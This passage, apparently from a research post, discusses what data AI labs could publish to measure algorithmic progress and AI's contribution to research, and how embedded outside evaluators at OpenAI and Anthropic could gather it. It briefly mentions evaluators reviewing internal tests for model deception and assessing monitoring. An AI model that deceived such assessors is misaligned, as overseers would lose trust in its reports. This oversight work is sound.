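Manager surveys cost much less, but asking more managers doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Surveys would be most useful if managers predicted an experiment's results before it began. If the predictions proved accurate, a lab could give more weight to managers' answers about changes too expensive to test.

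### The data labs could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three main unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs, how labs divide R&D spending between inputs, and how much AI models contribute to research. The table lists the main data they request and whether outside evaluators working inside a lab could collect it, given suitable access.

| Data requested | Could embedded evaluators collect it? |
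|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including later stages of training | Yes, from training records |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Only if the lab runs the experiments |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Yes, from personnel records |
| Spending over time on experiments and on running agents for research | Yes, from compute accounts |
| Total R&D spending, with an index of input prices | Partly; the lab's finance staff would have to build the index |
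| Spending on data | Yes, from accounts and supplier contracts |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Yes, by reviewing projects and interviewing staff, though this requires judgement |
| Performance of AI systems on real training problems | Yes, if they can observe or run the work |
| Randomised trial of the gain from more capable models | No, but they could help design and check it |

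OpenAI's evaluators currently do work that doesn't require figures on staff or research spending. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

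METR's assessment at Anthropic came much closer to what Cunningham and colleagues want, because it examined why the company's progress had sped up. The main obstacle there was Anthropic's redactions.

A regression with developer effects needs only growth rates, so a lab could report, for example, that its compute for experiments grew 2.5-fold without revealing the total. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could apply the same definitions at both if its remit allowed. Two labs would still be only two clusters, so consistent figures from them would be most useful for checking experiments inside each company.
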